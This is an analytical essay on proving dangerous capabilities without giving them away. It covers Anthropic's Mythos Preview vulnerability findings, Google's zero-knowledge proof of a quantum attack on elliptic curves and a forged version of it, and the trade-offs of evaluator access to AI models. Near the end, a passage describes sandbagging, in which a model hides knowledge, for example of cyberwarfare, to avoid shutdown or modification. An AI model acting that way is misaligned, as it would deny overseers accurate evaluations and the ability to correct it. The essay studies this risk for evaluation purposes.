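Anthropic told parts of the US government about its Mythos model before it told the public. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*, the company briefed the Commerce Department, senior federal officials and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect banks, power plants and other essential services. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark later confirmed the company had briefed the Trump administration.

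Officials could hear the claim in a briefing, but they needed access to the model to test it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) found that CISA still had no access two weeks after the announcement, although the National Security Agency was using the model. According to Defense One (2026), CISA got full access only around June, and even then the White House had not given it clear instructions on how to use the model. For about two months, the agency best placed to warn hospitals and water companies therefore relied on other people's accounts of what the model could do.

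Britain's AISI described its first tests as "pre-deployment", which suggests that British officials also knew about the model early. The European Union seems to have been further behind. On 17 April, according to Fortune (2026), a European Commission spokesman said that Anthropic was discussing its models with the EU, including ones it had not released in Europe. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would be the first EU body with access.

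It is less clear what Anthropic's rivals knew. About a week before the announcement, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call with technology executives about AI model security and how to respond to cyberattacks. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, among the participants. heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout* adds Elon Musk of xAI. Neither report establishes that Amodei described Mythos Preview on the call. Google and Microsoft must have known something by then or soon afterwards, because they were partners at launch. There is no similar evidence for OpenAI or xAI.

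### What the sceptics said

Schneier and David Lie thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, but objected that it had shown only a "highlight reel". Schneier explained in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that nobody outside the company knew how often Mythos Preview reported flaws that did not exist. Other researchers had found that models which catch nearly every real flaw also tend to report plausible-sounding flaws in correct code. If Mythos Preview had the same weakness, skilled people would have to sort through thousands of false alarms, and the model would be much less useful to an attacker.

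They also objected to one company deciding whose software to protect first. They considered large vendors a sensible choice but argued that 50 organisations could not replace specialists in medical devices or industrial control systems. An attacker with that expertise might get more out of the model than Anthropic's own staff could. They wanted independent audits and compulsory publication of overall performance figures, which can include the rate of false alarms without identifying any unpatched flaw.

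AISLE, a security company, questioned whether the ability was new. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, showed that eight much smaller models could detect a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as an impressive find. This made the flaw weaker evidence of a leap in ability, but recognising a flaw that someone has already located may be easier than finding it in millions of lines of code.

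The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, gave Mythos Preview a harder test because they had already checked their code with several AI tools. The model found only one more flaw, a minor one, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. But curl is one of the most thoroughly audited programs in the world, so there may have been little left to find.

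Commercial motives made all of this harder to judge. Schneier called the launch "very much a PR play", though he thought people were right to worry about the implications. The Next Web reported that Anthropic was considering investment offers that valued it at more than $900 billion. White House officials also thought Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve many more users. If so, holding back the product cost it less revenue than it seemed, and was weaker evidence of sincerity.

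### How the claim held up

Six weeks after the announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) partly answered the question about false alarms. The company had used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had examined 1,752 flaws that the model rated as high or critical severity. They judged 90.6% to be real but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical.

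Partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Cloudflare, which helps run and protect many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious, and considered the model's false-alarm rate better than human testers'. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in version 148. These reports are stronger evidence than Anthropic's own count because the partners knew their code and had to fix the flaws. But Anthropic was paying for most of their use of the model, and many had let the project use their names.

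Anthropic publishes running totals for open-source software on a dashboard. These were the figures on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, which supports the claim that the model finds many real flaws. But they had reviewed only about a sixth of the total. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without outside review. The totals also include findings by other Claude models, so they don't show exactly how many flaws Mythos Preview found. Three of the totals fell in November because Anthropic found it had counted many duplicates.

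According to the dashboard, the firms agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 88.0% of 1,868 cases, almost the same as the 89% in April. In May, they confirmed barely three-fifths of the supposedly serious flaws, and that figure is the better guide to how far to trust a "critical" label from the model. It is lower partly because it counts false alarms as failures. The 88.0% also covers only findings on Anthropic's disclosure list, and the company gives priority to serious flaws when it reports them, so flaws that the firms had downgraded are probably under-represented.

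When an embargo ends, Anthropic publishes the document behind the hash so that anyone can check that the two match. By November, maintainers and other authorities had issued 733 public identifiers for the findings. Those already published cover flaws in well-known software such as Linux, OpenSSL and PostgreSQL, and people no longer have to rely on Anthropic's word for these flaws.

Epoch AI, a research group, combined about 15 tests of hacking ability and found in June that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Most of the tests measured how well a model can turn a known flaw into an attack, and Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly much better at this than earlier models.

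It was less conclusive about finding flaws. At 21 major organisations, the number of serious flaws made public was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic's free credits had paid for a lot of extra searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. So the claims about real flaws and about attacks have held up well, while the claim of a leap in finding flaws is still unproven.

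Anthropic did not keep the capability to itself for long. The Next Web reported that a small group in a private online forum gained unauthorised access to the model on the day of the announcement. Anthropic could in principle cut them off, since using a model does not require a copy of its weights, whereas Kaminsky could not take back what had leaked. GPT-5.5 soon matched the early version of Mythos Preview in AISI's harder test. On 2 June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to the project and predicted that many other developers would have similar models within 6 to 12 months (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). By August it was offering a successor, Mythos 5, through its code-scanning product (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

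Defenders have struggled to use the head start. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and in May some of them asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. By November, as far as Anthropic knew, maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws it had reported. The usual 90-day embargo dates from a time when finding a serious flaw took an expert weeks. Now that models find flaws faster than people can repair them, more embargoes will end before a patch is ready, and publishing the details on schedule would then help attackers more than anyone else.

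## Google's proof of a quantum attack it did not publish

Maintainers can patch most software flaws within months, but replacing a type of cryptography used across the internet takes years. At the end of March 2026, Google Quantum AI and co-authors from Stanford, Berkeley and the Ethereum Foundation announced a way for a future quantum computer to break one such type with far fewer computing resources than earlier methods. They kept the method secret and published a zero-knowledge proof that they had it.

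The announcement concerned elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much of the web. A Bitcoin owner has a private key, a secret number up to 78 digits long, and anyone who recovers it can spend the owner's coins. To get the matching public key, a computer takes a fixed point on a curve and adds it to itself the number of times given by the private key. This is quick, but no ordinary computer can work backwards from the public key to the private one in any reasonable time. The mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could.

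No existing quantum computer can carry out the attack. Today's machines typically have a few hundred qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, and these make frequent errors. The attack needs reliable "logical" qubits, each built from many physical ones. How soon it becomes possible therefore depends partly on how many qubits and operations it needs.

### Why the team withheld the circuits

In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits would be enough for the attack, nearly 20 times fewer than an earlier estimate. A machine that had done half of the calculation in advance could find a private key about 9 minutes after receiving the public key. Bitcoin takes about 10 minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief could sometimes redirect a payment before it was recorded.

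The same team had published earlier attacks of this kind in full. This time they thought a detailed design might help criminals or hostile states. They also thought silence was dangerous, because people who overestimate the resources an attack needs may put off switching to cryptography that quantum computers can't break. An unsupported warning could also do damage, since a cryptocurrency's value depends on public confidence. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) said the team had consulted the US government, and they urged other researchers to follow the team's example.

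Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who found the improvement in 2025, had planned to publish it as usual. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) recalls that he met resistance and that the zero-knowledge proof was a compromise.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

Suppose an inspector can tell a new counterfeit medicine from the real one by looking at a tablet. She wants to prove this to a pharmacist, but if she reveals what gives the fakes away, the counterfeiters will correct it. She can prove it like this:

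1. The pharmacist has a bottle of real tablets and a bottle of fakes, which look identical to him.
2. Out of her sight, he tosses a coin to decide which bottle to take a tablet from.
3. She looks at the tablet and says whether it is real.
4. They repeat this 20 times, with a new tablet each time.

If the inspector were guessing, she would have a one in two chance of being right each time, and about a one in a million chance all 20 times. So if she makes no mistakes, the pharmacist can be almost certain that she can tell the tablets apart. But he has learned nothing about how she does it, because he already knew every answer she gave.

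In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, the quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson notes that mathematicians of the 1500s similarly proved they could solve certain equations by challenging their rivals to contests. Google's team could not demonstrate its attack this way, because no quantum computer can run it. The team also wanted a proof that anyone could check without its help. The inspector's demonstration convinces only the pharmacist, because anyone who watched a recording could suspect that the two had agreed on the answers beforehand.

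### How Google's proof checks a secret circuit

A quantum circuit is a list of simple operations, called gates, on qubits. The security company Trail of Bits, in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, gives an example that adds 1 to a three-digit binary number:

1. If the last two digits are both 1, flip the first.
2. If the last digit is 1, flip the middle one.
3. Flip the last digit.

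Starting from 011, which is 3 in binary, these steps give 111, then 101, then 100, which is 4. The first step is a Toffoli gate, which flips one qubit only if two others are both 1. Toffoli gates are much harder to run on real hardware than the other two kinds, so their number largely determines how long an attack takes.

Google's secret circuits add two points on the curve that Bitcoin uses, which is the most expensive step in the attack. A quantum computer would run such a circuit on a vast number of inputs at once, but an ordinary computer can test it on one input at a time. The team wrote a public checking program that takes a secret circuit as its input and does four things:

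1. It publishes a hash commitment to the circuit.
2. It uses the circuit's own contents to generate 9,024 random-looking test inputs.
3. It runs the circuit on each input, and stops if any answer is wrong.
4. It counts the qubits and gates, and stops if there are more than the stated limits.

The team then used a tool called SP1 to prove that the program had run to the end. Trail of Bits explains the principle with a program that adds two secret numbers and publishes the total. If they are 2 and 3, anyone can verify that the program produced 5, but nobody can tell whether it added 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. SP1 records the state of a simulated processor after every instruction. Each state follows from the previous one by fixed rules, so SP1 can express the whole run as equations and produce a short proof that they all hold, without revealing the secret values.

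For Google's two circuits, the public learned these upper limits:

| Circuit | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | All operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed to use fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | 17 million |
| Designed to use fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | 17 million |

The test inputs serve the same purpose as the pharmacist's coin tosses. If Google had chosen the inputs, it could have picked ones that a faulty circuit happened to get right. But the inputs depend on the circuit's contents, so changing a single gate changes all of them.

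A cheat could still make thousands of slightly different faulty circuits and hope that one passed. A circuit that gets 1% of inputs wrong would pass 900 random tests about once in 8,500 attempts, so trial and error would easily produce one that passed. Its chance of passing 9,024 tests is less than 1 in 10³⁹ (0.99 to the power of 9,024). The proof therefore makes it practically certain that the circuit is right on at least 99% of inputs, provided the checking program works properly.

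The proof is much stronger evidence than a hash commitment alone. A commenter on Aaronson's blog asked how anyone could know what Google's hash stood for, but withdrew the objection after Gidney replied that the proof ties the hash to a circuit that passed the tests.

### What the proof leaves to argument

The proof covers a single addition of two points, whereas the full attack needs many. Adding points one at a time would take 512 steps for a 256-bit key. Handling 16 steps at once reduces this to 32, and published shortcuts remove four more, leaving 28. Each of these also has to look up values in a table three times, at a cost of about 196,600 Toffoli gates. The totals are:

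- 28 × (2,700,000 + 196,600) ≈ 81 million gates for the circuit with fewer qubits
- 28 × (2,100,000 + 196,600) ≈ 64 million gates for the other

The paper gives limits of 90 million and 70 million for the whole attack, which leaves some room for minor overhead. It also allows for 16 extra qubits and rounds the totals up to 1,200 and 1,450 qubits.

The cryptography firm Symbolic Software examined these steps in *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress*. The firm considered the calculation reasonable, but noted that the proof would not catch a mistake in any other part of the attack. It also wanted a fuller account of how errors build up over 28 additions. If each addition went wrong 1% of the time, roughly a quarter of attempts might fail. An attacker could try again, so this gap makes little difference to the danger.

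The estimate of 500,000 physical qubits is much less certain. It assumes that engineers can keep errors to about one in a thousand operations on a machine far larger than any that exists, which no proof about a circuit can establish. Several commenters on Aaronson's blog dismissed the announcement as marketing for similar reasons. They mostly accepted that the circuit was smaller but doubted that anyone would soon have a machine that could run it.

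Symbolic Software called the paper "a strong signal that is not yet conclusive evidence". It still advised its clients to design new systems with cryptography that resists quantum computers, because wasting some money by preparing too early is better than risking permanently exposing secrets by preparing too late.

The proof revealed a little about the method, including that the circuits handle several steps at once. Babbush and colleagues judged this harmless because all recent work does the same. They also noted the irony that the proof relies on elliptic curves, so someone with a large quantum computer could forge it.

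### The forged proof

Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits forged such a proof in April 2026 with an ordinary computer. He claimed to have a circuit with 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations and no Toffoli gates, and Google's software accepted the proof.

Ryan had found two mistakes in the checking program without breaking the cryptography. The program did not check that each instruction in the secret circuit was valid, so he could use an invalid code that made it carry out a Toffoli gate without counting it. His circuit actually used almost 6 million Toffoli gates.

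The program also let a gate use the same qubit for its inputs and its output, which resets that qubit to zero. No real quantum gate can do this, because gates must be reversible and a reset destroys information. Most of the difficulty in designing a small circuit is in clearing intermediate results without breaking this rule. Ryan could ignore the rule and build his circuit largely from ordinary computer logic.

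Google fixed the program, and its claims about its own circuits were unaffected. But for about two weeks, the published proof showed only that Google had either a very good circuit or a way to fool the checker. A claim of zero Toffoli gates was obviously absurd, but a forger who claimed a 20% improvement might have been believed and could have frightened cryptocurrency owners for no reason.

Trail of Bits concluded that zero-knowledge proofs still require trust, but in programming languages, compilers and cryptographers rather than scientific experts. Outsiders can at least inspect these. Ryan found the mistakes because Google had published the checking program with clear instructions, and fixing the mistakes made the proof more trustworthy.

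### How others found the circuits

On 1 June 2026, about two months after the announcement, Gidney congratulated André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, on matching Google's circuits. Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, published the full design and the code. His circuits need slightly more qubits than Google's and slightly fewer gates:

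| Circuit | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |

The main idea came from Google's team. Adding points on a curve involves a kind of division, which computers carry out with a version of Euclid's method for finding common divisors. The usual version updates two pairs of numbers side by side, and a quantum computer needs qubits for all of them. It takes fewer qubits to work through the first pair alone, keep a compact record of each choice, and then replay the record on the second pair. Ivezic (2026), in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, traces this technique to a paper the team published in October 2025 about a different quantum algorithm.

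Gidney wrote that the team had known all along that anyone could "put two and two together" from its earlier papers. Different quantum circuits share the same basic parts, so keeping one improvement secret means withholding others. He had not expected the secret to last the year.

The reproduction removed most of the remaining doubt about the size of the circuits, because anyone can now inspect a complete design. Google's claim held up, although what it withheld stayed secret for only about two months.

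Others soon reported smaller circuits than Google's. ECDSA.Fail, a public contest in which people and AI agents build on each other's circuits, drew more than 100 participants. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) report in *ECDSA.Fail* that by 26 July the best entry scored less than half of Google's figure for qubits multiplied by Toffoli gates. The contest's task was somewhat easier, but a version adapted for the real attack needed 1,162 qubits and 1.68 million gates, fewer of each than either of Google's circuits. Long and colleagues caution that the groups count gates in different ways.

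By November, researchers had published a design for the whole attack with about 1,450 logical qubits and 40 million Toffoli gates, compared with Google's 70 million. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) used the contest's circuits to divide the attack into 102 shorter runs, each with 1,246 qubits and 11.9 million gates. This takes more work in total, but a quantum computer would need to run without errors for less time at a stretch.

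### Gidney's reasons for publishing openly

After Schrottenloher's paper, Gidney concluded: "We should just publish openly." He gave three reasons.

He thought that announcing a secret draws attention to it. Quantum computing is a tiny field, and he estimated that wide publicity could multiply the number of people working on a problem by 100. He cited a new public contest to improve the circuits as a direct result of the Google paper. The events fit his argument, but an open paper reporting a tenfold improvement would also have attracted people, and it would have given them the circuit to start from. The publicity helps explain why the secret didn't last long, but it doesn't show that secrecy made things worse than publication would have.

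Gidney's second reason was proof of feasibility. He recalled George Dantzig, who as a student solved two unsolved problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Other governments learned from Hiroshima only that a bomb was possible, but Google's proof also showed researchers exactly how small a circuit they could hope for. Aaronson had said on 1 April that other groups might soon find the circuit once they knew it existed. But Schrottenloher also had the October paper, so his success after two months doesn't show how quickly someone could have succeeded with the proof alone.

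Gidney also worried about physical danger. If someone proves they hold a valuable secret, criminals and governments know whom to threaten for it. He thought it would be "idiotic" to publish such a proof in a world where quantum computers could already break keys. No such machine exists yet, and he reported no threats. Any believable capability claim carries the same risk, but a zero-knowledge proof is just as convincing from an anonymous author. Governments that warned of an invasion or a secret weapon had to put their names to the claim, because listeners were relying on their reputation. Someone publishing a zero-knowledge proof could stay anonymous, although in a small field colleagues might guess who it was.

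Google wanted to warn defenders without helping attackers, and the warning worked fairly well. Symbolic Software changed its advice within weeks, and Quanta Magazine's *New Advances Bring the Era of Quantum Computers Closer Than Ever* (2026) quoted outside physicists who took the result seriously and urged people to switch. A Caltech team announced a design for a smaller quantum computer at the same time, but it left some key steps of its error correction vague and gave no comparable proof. Quanta reported that outsiders found the team's claims hard to evaluate fully.

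Withholding the circuits did much less good. To protect anyone, the secret would have had to last until a suitable quantum computer existed, and then until the people at risk had switched to safer cryptography. Two months is very short compared with the time that switching will take. Google plans to stop using the vulnerable cryptography by 2029, and the US government by 2035. About 1.7 million bitcoins sit in an old format that exposes their public keys, and many of their owners will never switch because they have lost their private keys or abandoned the coins.

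By the same reasoning, publishing the circuits in March would have done little immediate harm, since nobody could run them. Gidney thinks a machine that could run them is possible within years but not likely. He judged the benefits of the proof "negligible" and its drawbacks "many". He was probably right about the benefits, but the drawbacks so far also look small. Other researchers had to wait two months for a design they could study, and Trail of Bits spent some time on a bug.

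Symbolic Software was more concerned about the precedent. Google's researchers are credible, but a less careful group could use the same method to make a claim that nobody can fully examine. Cryptographers normally expect to look for errors in a published attack and improve on it. A zero-knowledge proof only lets them confirm the statement that the author chose to prove.

Aaronson had at first leaned towards secrecy. Google's decision reminded him of Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who calculated in 1940 how much uranium a bomb would need and did not publish the figure. The cryptographers he most respected told him that their field had decades of experience with such decisions, and that the answer was to publish. They thought that if this frightened people who were still using vulnerable systems, that might be what was needed.

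### The attacks that Anthropic published in full

Anthropic followed that tradition in July 2026, when it published two attacks that Mythos Preview had found. One was on HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that was designed to resist quantum computers and was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. The model found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics after about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. Breaking the smallest version now takes about 2³⁸ steps instead of 2⁶⁴, which makes it 67 million times easier. The larger versions are still impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as intended.

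The other attack was on a weakened form of AES, the cipher that encrypts most internet traffic. The standard 128-bit version scrambles data in 10 rounds, and researchers study versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin the full version has. Mythos Preview sped up the best attack on a 7-round version by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack remains impractical, since an attacker would first need to get 2¹⁰⁵ messages of their choice encrypted.

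Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and gave advance copies of its work to the US government and companies. It then published both papers in full, with working code for the HAWK attack and a record of the model's reasoning for the AES attack. On 29 July the HAWK team confirmed the attack and withdrew from the competition, according to The Hacker News (2026).

Readers can check the HAWK attack by running the code, but nobody can run the AES attack, so they have to follow the argument in the paper. Two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct. A partial disclosure of the AES attack would have been almost useless because readers could not have followed the whole argument.

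The HAWK attack would probably not have stayed secret for long. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) quotes Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, as saying that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week.

Anthropic had an easier decision than Google because no product used HAWK and the full version of AES was unaffected. Although existing computers could run the attack on the smallest version of HAWK, it could not hurt anyone at the time. Google's attack could not either, because no machine existed that could run it, but it had a huge number of potential victims.

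Anthropic also announced some results without details, because it was still checking them. One was an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. Anthropic said the attack could recover a key in under an hour on a desktop computer. The company could prove a claim like this by recovering secret keys chosen by sceptics, without describing the method or using a zero-knowledge proof.

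The company asked what researchers should do if a model finds an attack that works immediately on systems in use, and said that universities, governments and industry would have to answer together. In that case, even two months of secrecy could matter a great deal, because attackers would already have the computers they needed. But a public proof that the attack existed would prompt others to look for it, so telling the defenders privately first would be safer.

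## What model weights and evaluations can prove, and what they give away

Anthropic could prove its attack on LEA by recovering keys that sceptics chose. A developer can prove what an AI model can do in much the same way, by letting a sceptic set the model a problem and check the answer. The developer can do this without telling rivals how it trained the model.

But an AI developer also has to protect the model's weights. A spy who learned how the atomic bomb worked still needed plutonium and factories to build one, while someone who copies a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough computing power to run it. Each copy works as well as the original and costs almost nothing to make. Once the weights have been copied, the developer can't cut off access the way it can by closing a customer's account.

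### What each level of access shows

Developers can give outsiders anything from a test score to the weights themselves. Better evidence generally gives more away:

| What the sceptic gets | What it can show | What it can give away |
|---|---|---|
| A published score | Little, unless the sceptic trusts the developer | That the result is possible |
| A live demonstration | That the developer can solve the problems shown | The solutions |
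| Queries of the sceptic's choice | How the model responds to many different requests | Enough answers to train an imitation |
| A version without refusals | What the model can do but would normally decline to do | Dangerous help, to anyone who gets access |
| Fine-tuning | What some further training would bring out | Ways to remove safeguards, and some design details |
| The weights | Anything that testers know how to test | The whole capability, permanently |

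A published score is still only a claim about capability. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* notes that developers can pick their best runs. They can also report only results obtained with safeguards on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed those safeguards.

A live demonstration is more convincing, especially if the sceptic sets the problem. But someone watching a screen can't tell whether the answers come from the model in question, a different model or a person. How much a demonstration gives away depends on the problem. Watching a model break into a system that the sceptic built for the test doesn't teach anyone how to break into a real one.

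A sceptic who can query the model can ask many questions and vary the wording. The public version is poorly suited to this, because developers train it to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block others. Limits on how fast customers can send requests may also leave testers with too few attempts for a meaningful result. Developers therefore sometimes switch off the filters and give testers a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse. A dishonest tester could use this version to plan a real cyberattack.

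Fine-tuning means training a model further on chosen examples. It can bring out abilities that no prompt would, and shows roughly what a thief could do with the weights. Testers may also see some of the model's internal calculations, which can reveal its design. Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), a language model gives every possible token a score. There may be 100,000 scores, but the model calculates them all from a much shorter list of internal numbers. A tester who collects enough scores can work out the length of that list, which is a clue to the model's size.

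Testers can do nearly all of this without holding the weights. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let testers work through a controlled connection or at its offices. Some risk remains. Researchers have shown that detailed access to a model's internal calculations can be enough to reconstruct parts of it.

### How answers can copy a model

Even ordinary queries can let a rival copy part of a capability through distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers to many prompts. In 2023, a Stanford team spent less than $500 generating 52,000 example instructions and answers with an OpenAI model, then trained a small Meta model on them to make a chatbot called Alpaca. Berkeley researchers later found that such imitations had picked up the original's style much better than its knowledge.

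Distillation works better when each answer contains more information. Suppose a rival asks a model to diagnose a patient, and the model answers "flu". If the rival also sees that the model gave flu a 60% probability, a cold 30% and pneumonia 10%, it can teach its own model much more from the same question. The written reasoning that many models produce before they answer is useful for the same reason.

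Testers want to see the probabilities and the reasoning too. The reasoning can show whether a model failed because it couldn't do the task or because it was declining to, so hiding it from everyone to prevent distillation makes test results harder to interpret. A developer would do better to hide the reasoning from customers and show it to testers. A test usually takes far fewer queries than a rival would need to copy a model's general abilities, and the developer knows who the testers are. But a few thousand expert-level answers about one dangerous subject could be valuable training material, so the records of a test may need as much protection as the test itself.

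### Why a success proves more than a failure

Success on a well-designed test proves that a model can do the tested task, such as writing a working attack on a program it has never seen. A sceptic still has to rule out hidden help and memorised answers, and the test may be easier than the real task. AISI's simulated networks, for example, had no defenders.

A failure has many possible explanations, including bad luck. A model that succeeds in 2% of attempts will fail all 20 of a tester's attempts about two times in three, but an attacker who can try 200 times has a 98% chance of at least one success. Testers who can see the model's probabilities can sometimes estimate such a low success rate without waiting for a success.

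Weak elicitation is another, because bringing out a model's full ability takes time that testers often lack. According to *Expanding External Access*, AISI and Apollo Research, a British group that tests models for deception, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The European Union's code of practice for such models suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. With only a week or so, testers can usually find the obvious problems but can't design new tests or rerun ones that went wrong.

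A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) notes that researchers had already observed language models giving answers that contradicted what the models internally represented as true. This may just be a side effect of training models to please people. A more worrying but more speculative possibility is that a model that understands its situation would hide its knowledge of cyberwarfare to avoid being shut down or changed by its developers. Fine-tuning can sometimes recover a hidden ability, and testers with access to the model's internal workings can look for signs of one, but neither method can rule out sandbagging.

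Warnings are easier to prove than reassurances. A developer can show that its model has a dangerous capability with one good demonstration, but its only evidence that the model lacks the capability is a list of things people tried. That list is convincing only if those people were skilled, had enough time and wanted to succeed.

### Tests with secret answers

So far, only the developer has had something to keep secret. But if a government's scientists write a test of what a model knows about biological weapons, publishing the answers would create a weapons handbook. The scientists may not want to share the answers with the developer, and the developer may not want to give the government its model.

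Bricman proposed a way to publish such an exam without its answers, which he called hashmarking. It works like this:

1. Several experts write questions and answers. They turn each answer into a hash, mixing in the text of the question, and send the questions and hashes to an auditor.
2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions without the hashes. The experts answer the ones they can, hash their answers in the same way and send them back.
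3. The auditor drops any question that too few experts answered, or on which their hashes disagree. The auditor never sees a readable answer.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions with the hashed answers. A developer puts the questions to its model, hashes the model's answers and counts the matches.

Anyone who already knows an answer can check it against the hash, which looks like a meaningless string to everyone else. But the hash matches only if the answer is identical character for character, so "acetic acid" would not match "ethanoic acid", although they are the same substance. The method therefore works only for questions with one short, standard answer, such as the name of a chemical, and can't be used to grade a plan or a laboratory procedure.

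Short answers are also easier to guess. An attacker can hash every plausible answer until one matches, as the thieves could with the museum's four-letter word. Bricman's main defence is a deliberately slow hash function. With his suggested settings, one guess takes about a minute on one core of an ordinary processor. Trying 10,000 chemical names would take a week on one core, but less than two hours on 100 cores. Hashing each answer together with its question forces the attacker to start again for each question.

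AI makes guessing easier. A mediocre model might rarely give the right answer first but often include it among its 100 most likely guesses, which one processor core could check in less than two hours. An attacker could then use the exam to confirm what had been only a vague suspicion. Bricman considered revealing only the total number of correct answers, but an attacker could vary one answer at a time and see whether the total changed.

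Hashmarks also can't reveal whether the model, or the developer reporting its score, is honest. A model that hides what it knows gets a low score. Hashmarks are therefore most useful to a developer that sincerely wants to know whether its model has dangerous knowledge and can't get the answers any other way.

### Escrow

For some subjects, the questions are dangerous too. Asking which of four changes would make a virus more stable reveals that one of them does. Even if such questions were mixed in with hundreds of harmless ones, someone who knows the field could probably pick them out.

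Escrow lets the authors have a model tested without publishing the test or the model. They give the test to a trusted intermediary, and the developer provides a copy of the model. The intermediary runs the test, reports the score, and then deletes both. Companies use a similar arrangement when they leave money with a neutral party until a sale is complete.

Unlike money, a file can be returned while a copy is kept, so the intermediary would find it hard to prove that it had kept nothing. Its computers would also hold several developers' weights and the most dangerous tests, which would make them a prime target for spies. And a large model may run properly only on the developer's own systems. The intermediary could instead send an inspector to the developer's data centre with the test, and have the inspector check that the developer erased the questions and the records afterwards. The weights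 would then stay with the developer, but the test's authors would have to trust the inspector to notice if the developer secretly copied their questions.

Two companies in the same country may be able to agree on an intermediary, particularly if both can sue it, but rival states usually can't agree on one. Physicists worked on this problem for nuclear warheads before anyone worked on it for AI.

### How inspectors could verify a warhead without seeing inside it

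A treaty might require a country to dismantle 1,000 nuclear warheads. Inspectors would want to know that the objects it dismantles are real warheads, because the country could hand over fakes and keep the originals. But a measurement good enough to tell a real warhead from a fake would normally reveal the warhead's design. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a test that reveals only whether two objects match.

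The test needs a template, meaning a warhead that the inspector already believes is real. The inspector could get one by choosing a missile at random during a surprise visit, since a country is unlikely to put fakes on the missiles it relies on. The host country and the inspector then proceed as follows, with made-up numbers:

1. Both objects sit in containers that hide them from the inspector. A beam of neutrons will pass through each one to a panel of detectors that works like X-ray film, and denser parts of the warhead will let fewer neutrons through.
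2. Before the test, the host secretly loads two panels with counts that form a negative of the expected picture. If a real warhead lets 300 neutrons through at some point, the host loads 700 there. If it lets 450 through at another, the host loads 550.
3. The inspector decides at random which panel goes behind the template and which goes behind the object under test.
4. They expose both objects to the same beam for the same time.
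5. The inspector reads the totals. Behind a real warhead, every point on the panel shows about 1,000, so the picture is blank. If a fake lets 400 neutrons through where a real warhead lets 300 through, the panel shows about 1,100 at that point.

A dishonest host could load one panel to suit the fake. But if the inspector puts that panel behind the template, the picture won't be blank. The inspector chooses at random, as with the pharmacist's coin toss, so the host has a one in two chance of escaping detection each round and about a one in a thousand chance over ten rounds.

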